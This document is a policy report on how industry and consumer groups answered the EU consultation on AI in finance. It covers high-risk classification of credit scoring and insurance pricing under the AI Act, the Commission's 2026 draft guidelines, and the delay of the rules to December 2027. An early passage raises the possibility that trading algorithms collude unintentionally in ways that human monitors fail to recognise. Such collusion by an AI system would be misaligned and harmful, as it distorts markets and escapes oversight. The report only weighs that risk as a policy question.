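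FIA and FIA EPTA rejected a related fear, saying their members saw no indications of trading algorithms "colluding" or manipulating the market. They wrote that firms use machine learning mainly to forecast prices and improve execution, and that people design, test and monitor every strategy within preset limits. Their response addresses deliberate collusion but not unintended collusion, which human monitors might fail to recognise. They accepted that market surveillance would have to adapt as AI trading spreads.

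On sudden losses of liquidity, they pointed to existing EU rules that require firms to keep their algorithms from contributing to disorderly markets. These rules work better against a single faulty algorithm than against many firms withdrawing from the market at once, each for a sensible reason.

None of these respondents documented a case of herding caused by AI, and neither did the European Parliament in its 2025 resolution. Parliament said that most financial firms rely on a few technology providers, and that concentration among providers of AI investment advice may lead to herding. It also asked whether the exit plans that firms must have under DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, would work for AI models hosted by a provider. This matters because a bank that changes provider may have to adapt and test a new model from scratch. In its reply, the European Commission said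 that DORA and other rules already address these risks and that it would keep monitoring them, but it did not answer the question about exit plans.

### Bias, explanations and AI-washing

The sharpest disagreement was over whether AI creates new risks for customers or only new versions of old ones. AFME, ICMA, FIA and FIA EPTA took the second view, arguing that firms already manage problems such as bias and hallucinations through their ordinary risk controls. AFME and FIA mentioned the "three lines of defence", under which the staff who run a system are responsible for its risks, a separate risk or compliance team checks them, and internal auditors check both.

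BETTER FINANCE complained that EU rules concentrate on whether firms understand their AI. It wanted clear explanations for the people whose data the systems process, and a right to human review that goes beyond credit, insurance pricing and investment advice. No industry answer showed that internal controls would provide these. A lender can have all three lines of control in place and still leave an applicant with no idea why its model rejected them. BETTER FINANCE offered few concrete cases of harm, and acknowledged that the risks were hard to assess fully because AI systems are difficult to test.

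AAE's views were closer to BETTER FINANCE's than those of the other industry and professional respondents were. It wrote that automation can cause significant harm before anyone detects a bias, and that actuaries sometimes prefer a simpler model they can fully explain, even if it is less precise. It also wrote that AI could reduce bias by revealing links between a permitted factor and a protected characteristic, such as postcode and ethnicity, that traditional actuarial tools miss. An insurer can correct such a link only after finding it, and nothing requires the insurer to look for one.

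AAE and BETTER FINANCE were also both concerned about very detailed pricing. As insurers learn more about each customer, they can charge each one closer to the expected cost of their claims, until people with high risks can no longer afford cover. Insurance Europe presented the same technique as a benefit because it allows discounts for good drivers. If total claims stay the same, someone else must eventually pay for those discounts. Insurance Europe's best reply is that monitoring may also persuade people to drive more carefully, which would reduce total claims.

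More data does not always make insurance prices more accurate. BETTER FINANCE warned of overfitting, in which a model treats coincidences in past data as real patterns. If an insurer divides its customers by hundreds of characteristics, some groups will contain only a handful of people, and one expensive claim can make the whole group look risky.

BETTER FINANCE made a similar point about advice, saying that a product can match a customer's data and still be wrong for them. A system might offer someone a technology fund because they often read about technology shares, even though they need the money for a house next year.

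BETTER FINANCE's most distinctive complaint was about AI-washing, which means selling simple automation as sophisticated AI. It said that some robo-advisers claim to use AI when they do not and that fraudsters use the term "AI" to attract victims, and it wanted accurate labels. Firms have mixed incentives, because calling a product AI may attract customers but can also bring it under the AI Act. AAE, for instance, argued that generalised linear models, a long-established statistical method in insurance pricing, are not the kind of AI that needs new governance. A company could therefore be tempted to advertise a pricing tool as AI while describing it to the supervisor as ordinary statistics.

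## What respondents wanted from the AI Act, and what the EU has done since

In the third part of the questionnaire, DG FISMA asked what help firms needed with the AI Act. Most of this part concerns the two high-risk uses in finance, which are credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance.

Questions 34 to 38 are about the limits of those uses. Respondents tick the uses relevant to them, describe the business process around the AI, and name related functions they would keep apart from the high-risk use. They explain why in question 37 and give examples in question 38. In question 39, they say whether they can tell if their own systems meet the Act's definition of AI.

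Three of the other four questions are about guidance. DG FISMA asked whether firms wanted guidance for finance on the AI Act's requirements (question 40), and whether they wanted to know what supervisors expect under existing financial law for high-risk uses (41) and for all others (42). The fourth, question 43, is about financial rules that could impede AI, such as a ban on risk models that nobody can fully explain. DG FISMA did not ask whether existing rules leave customers unprotected.

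In Question 37 of its consultation document, the European Commission asked respondents to explain why certain functions "would/should" fall outside the high-risk uses. This wording is flawed because it combines a question about what the law means with one about what it ought to be, and the answers often mix the two.

### When a listed use is not high-risk

Article 6(3) of the Act lets a provider take a system out of the high-risk category if it meets any one of four conditions. The European Commission explained them in its 2026 draft guidelines, mostly with examples from other sectors. In a bank they would work roughly like this:

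1. **A narrow procedural task.** The system converts scans into text, sorts documents by type or finds duplicates. It may not rank documents by how useful they are.
2. **Improving the result of finished human work.** The system points out a contradiction in a loan officer's completed report. It may not produce a materially different result.
3. **Detecting patterns in past decisions.** The system compares a finished decision with earlier ones and flags an unusual refusal. A person must then review the case properly, and the system may not propose a new outcome.
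4. **Preparing an assessment.** The system finds the lending rules that apply. It may not recommend what to do with the applicant.

The provider decides for itself whether it meets a condition, and the authorities can check that decision. The Commission wants the conditions read narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

DG FISMA listed all four conditions in question 37 but left out the rule that limits them most, which denies the exemption to any system that profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or economic situation. Simply grouping people by age does not necessarily count. The rule applies even if the person profiled is not the customer. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool that checks hiring decisions loses its exemption because it also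 evaluates the recruiters. A tool that checked lending decisions and rated the loan officers would presumably lose it too.

An AI tool might sort the 30 scanned pages of a mortgage application, label each as a payslip, a bank statement or an identity document, file it, and report that the March payslip is missing. This tool arguably does not evaluate creditworthiness. If a supervisor disagreed, the provider could still claim that sorting is a narrow procedural task. The Commission accepts a similar argument for a tool that organises information from CVs. The sorting tool also does not profile anyone, because it handles personal data without judging the applicant.

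Another tool uses the applicant's income, debts and payment history to score how likely they are to repay, from 0 to 100. This scoring is itself the high-risk use. The tool also profiles the applicant, so none of the four conditions can exempt it, even if a loan officer makes the final decision.

The exemption is harder to justify if the bank connects the two tools. Suppose the sorting tool also copies the salary from the payslip and passes it to the scoring tool. If it misreads €3,200 as €2,300, the score falls. Under the draft, linked components count as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, so the sorting tool would probably lose its exemption. That is in tension with recital 53 of the Act, which lists turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. Banks extract salaries because they affect the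 decision. A separate tool whose figures a person checks before scoring would have a stronger claim to the exemption.

### The models respondents wanted to exclude

The most common request in the insurance answers was to exclude generalised linear models (GLMs) from the AI Act. A GLM for life insurance might estimate the chance of death from age, smoking and occupation, giving each factor a weight calculated from past deaths. Insurance Europe argued that such models are not AI because they neither act autonomously nor adapt after release.

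On the European Commission's form, the Actuarial Association of Europe (AAE) asked whether an insurer that replaces a generalised linear model (GLM) with XGBoost would then have a model that falls under the Act, and if so, why the switch matters. XGBoost is a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The question is a good one because both models learn from past data how to make a prediction, so both seem to meet the definition's main criterion, inference. The definition does not require a system to adapt.

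AAE wanted autonomy to be the test for AI, with a threshold below which a system would not count. It would also have excluded simple linear regression, Bayesian algorithms and systems built on written rules. Actuaries can explain how a generalised linear model works, which makes errors easier to find. But being explainable is not a sufficient reason to exempt a model, because an insurer can fully understand a model that prices sick people out of cover.

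The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system gave the insurers some support. The guidelines exclude from that definition certain systems that use established methods "such as linear or logistic regression", and logistic regression is a generalised linear model (GLM). However, the passage is about systems that improve or speed up mathematical optimisation, and it is debatable whether a model that sets premiums is one of them.

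AAE's fallback arguments, in case GLMs do count as AI, look weaker. It suggested that pricing models might qualify for the exemption under the second or third condition of Article 6(3) because an actuary systematically reviews the results. Both conditions require the human work to come first, but in AAE's description the model runs first and a person checks it afterwards. A model that prices cover from an applicant's health would also profile that applicant, which rules out the exemption.

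### Existing law or more guidance

Technology firms and fund managers wanted the Commission to start from existing law. CCIA Europe called new legislation premature and said that if financial rules proved inadequate, the EU should adapt them rather than write separate ones for AI. It compared this to updating vehicle safety standards for self-driving cars. It also suggested that regulators develop stress tests for AI.

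The Investment Company Institute (ICI), an association of fund managers, took a similar position in a fifteenth known response. It wanted the Commission to consider how existing regulation applies before adding to it, and to base its guidance on risks and outcomes instead of on the technology. ICI's main positions matched those it had sent to the US Treasury a month earlier, so they were general views about AI regulation more than a reaction to the AI Act.

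BETTER FINANCE wanted more clarity about uses outside the high-risk category and called guidance "paramount" for protecting consumers across all financial sectors. But its answer to question 40 was a single sentence, and it wrote nothing under the questions about which functions to exempt.

These positions are partly compatible, since guidance can explain a law without adding to it. The main disagreement is over how clearly a firm can tell from a general rule what it must do. The law on investment advice requires a recommendation to suit the client, whether a person or a chatbot makes it. Industry groups can fairly say that this rule will outlast any particular technology. But it does not specify how many conversations an adviser should test before releasing a chatbot that words its advice differently each time.

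The insurance respondents were split. Insurance Europe wanted clearer definitions in the AI Act, and guidance on how insurers can use their existing quality controls and documentation to comply with it. It answered "No" to questions 41 and 42, which on the form means that supervisors' expectations under financial law are already clear. AAE, which represents actuaries, wanted guidance in both cases, combining general principles with advice for particular uses, and asked for EIOPA's help with insurance. It also found the Act's requirements for AI outside the high-risk category too vague, a position closer to that of the retail investors' federation than to that of the insurers.

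Insurance Europe did see legal obstacles to AI. It complained that insurers have no clear legal basis for training and testing systems on health data, and that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, generally bans fully automated decisions with legal effects. The GDPR makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, but Insurance Europe said that authorities interpret them too narrowly for insurers. Question 43 was about financial law, which does not include the GDPR, so DG FISMA could not have fixed these problems by changing its own rules.

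### The 2026 draft guidelines

The Commission had to publish guidelines on high-risk classification by 2 February 2026, as datalawgy noted in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). The Commission published only a draft, on 19 May. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a blog post by the compliance software company Secure Privacy, the Commission took comments until 23 July and planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year.

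It is unclear whether the answers to DG FISMA influenced the draft. In its introduction, the European Commission credits "a stakeholder consultation" and input from member states, but does not name the consultation. It probably meant the one the AI Office held in June and July 2025, which was about high-risk classification and covered every sector. DG FISMA may have passed on what it had learned, but the draft does not mention this.

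The draft can still be compared with what the insurance respondents had requested:

| Request | Made by | Position in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Treat GLMs as outside the Act | Insurance Europe, AAE | Left to the separate guidelines on the definition of AI |
| Count only policies that pay out on death as life insurance | Insurance Europe | Not followed: personal pensions count, although insurance-based investment products do not |
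| Keep accidents and work injuries out of health insurance | Insurance Europe | Not followed: both count |
| Limit "risk assessment and pricing" to setting premiums | Insurance Europe | Not followed: deciding whether to offer cover, and on what terms, also counts |
| Exclude models that do not assess individual customers | Insurance Europe | Partly followed: product design is outside, but setting a premium for a risk group is not |
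| Exclude fraud detection in insurance | Insurance Europe | Followed only where fraud detection is a separate system |

The Commission considers an AI system high-risk if an insurer uses it to predict the average medical costs of a group, adds its expenses and profit to the prediction, and charges the result to the group's members. This applies even if the insurer does not assess members individually, because they still pay a price based on the prediction.

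In lending, by contrast, a system that only sets the price of a loan is not high-risk under the European Commission's draft, even if it uses the borrower's credit score. A system that both assesses the borrower and sets the interest rate is high-risk. A bank could therefore keep its pricing system out of the high-risk category by separating it from its scoring system, although the borrower might pay the same high rate either way. Systems that only value collateral or monitor existing loans are also outside the high-risk category.

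A model that a bank uses only to calculate how much capital it must hold is not high-risk under the AI Act. It becomes high-risk if it also helps to decide who gets a mortgage, whichever purpose is the main one. This matters because EU banking law expects banks to use the ratings from these models in their lending decisions too. If a separate scoring system takes the capital model's rating as an input, only the scoring system is high-risk. Authorities will have to judge case by case whether the two systems are really separate.

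AAE had suggested that GLMs might qualify for the Act's exception for capital calculations. That seems unlikely under the draft, because the same rule applies to insurers. A model that sets life insurance premiums is high-risk even if the insurer also uses it to calculate capital.

If a bank adapts a general-purpose chatbot, not previously high-risk, to score loan applicants, the bank takes on the legal duties of a provider. The makers of such systems cannot rely on terms of service that exclude high-risk uses if their marketing promotes those uses.

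In question 38, DG FISMA asked for examples of financial systems that meet the conditions of Article 6(3). The draft contains such examples for recruitment and emergency services but, surprisingly, none for credit scoring or insurance. The Commission instead lists tools that need no exemption because they fall outside the two financial uses, such as those that help applicants fill in a form. The profiling rule may explain the omission, since a tool close enough to the credit decision to need an exemption will often profile the applicant, which makes it ineligible.

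The guidelines will not be binding even in their final form, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. But supervisors will probably start from them, and Secure Privacy advises firms that classify a system differently to keep a written justification. In *The Commission just drew the high-risk AI line for insurers*, Lehtmets (2026) considers classification more important than the deadline because it determines how much work an insurer has to do.

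### The delay to December 2027

In question 40, DG FISMA assumed there would be harmonised standards for high-risk AI, which are technical specifications that spell out how to meet the Act's requirements. A firm that follows them is presumed to comply. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

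The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because the standards were missing. It did so through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and dated 8 July 2026. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, as Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun. For credit scoring and life and health insurance, those duties now begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, calls this a significant postponement.

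Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks welcomed the extra time, but from August 2026 they still had to tell customers when they were dealing with a chatbot. The delay means that loan applicants and people buying life insurance must wait longer for the Act's protections.

Under the European Commission's draft, systems already in use when the high-risk rules begin to apply do not have to comply unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that introduces a scoring model in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. For models also used to calculate capital, the Commission refers to the definition of a material change in banking law, a test banks already know.

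### Guidance on financial law

EIOPA did the most to answer the request behind question 42. In August 2025 it published an opinion, addressed to national supervisors, on the governance and risk management of insurance AI that the AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk. The opinion explains how existing insurance law applies to these systems and adds no new requirements. Insurers should first assess how much harm a system could do, then choose controls to match. They should also be able to explain its results to different audiences, giving supervisors more technical detail than customers.

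EIOPA's opinion covers the car insurance algorithms that the high-risk category leaves out. It is close to what AAE had wanted, although it consists mainly of general principles, and it partly meets BETTER FINANCE's wish for clear explanations to customers. The resemblance is not evidence that the consultation led to the opinion, because EIOPA had been working on the subject since well before 2024 and held its own consultation on the draft. An expert group it set up had published principles for AI governance in 2021.

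In November 2025, the EBA finished comparing the AI Act with banking and payments law, focusing on credit scoring. It found no significant contradictions, which supports the provisional view that Rimmanen had presented a year earlier. Banks may still have to do some work to combine the two sets of rules, but the EBA saw no immediate need for new guidelines. That suits respondents who preferred to rely on existing law. Because compatible laws can still be vague, it is less helpful to a bank that wants to know how much testing is enough.

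Investment firms already had some guidance when the consultation opened. In May 2024, ESMA had published a statement on how MiFID applies when firms use AI to serve retail investors. BETTER FINANCE still asked for more clarity that September.

The European Parliament also thought that firms needed more help, and in its resolution of 25 November 2025 it called for guidance on how existing financial law applies to AI. This came 14 months after respondents had told DG FISMA what they found unclear. In its reply of March 2026, the Commission relied on existing rules to deal with dependence on a few AI providers, which is broadly what industry respondents would have wanted.
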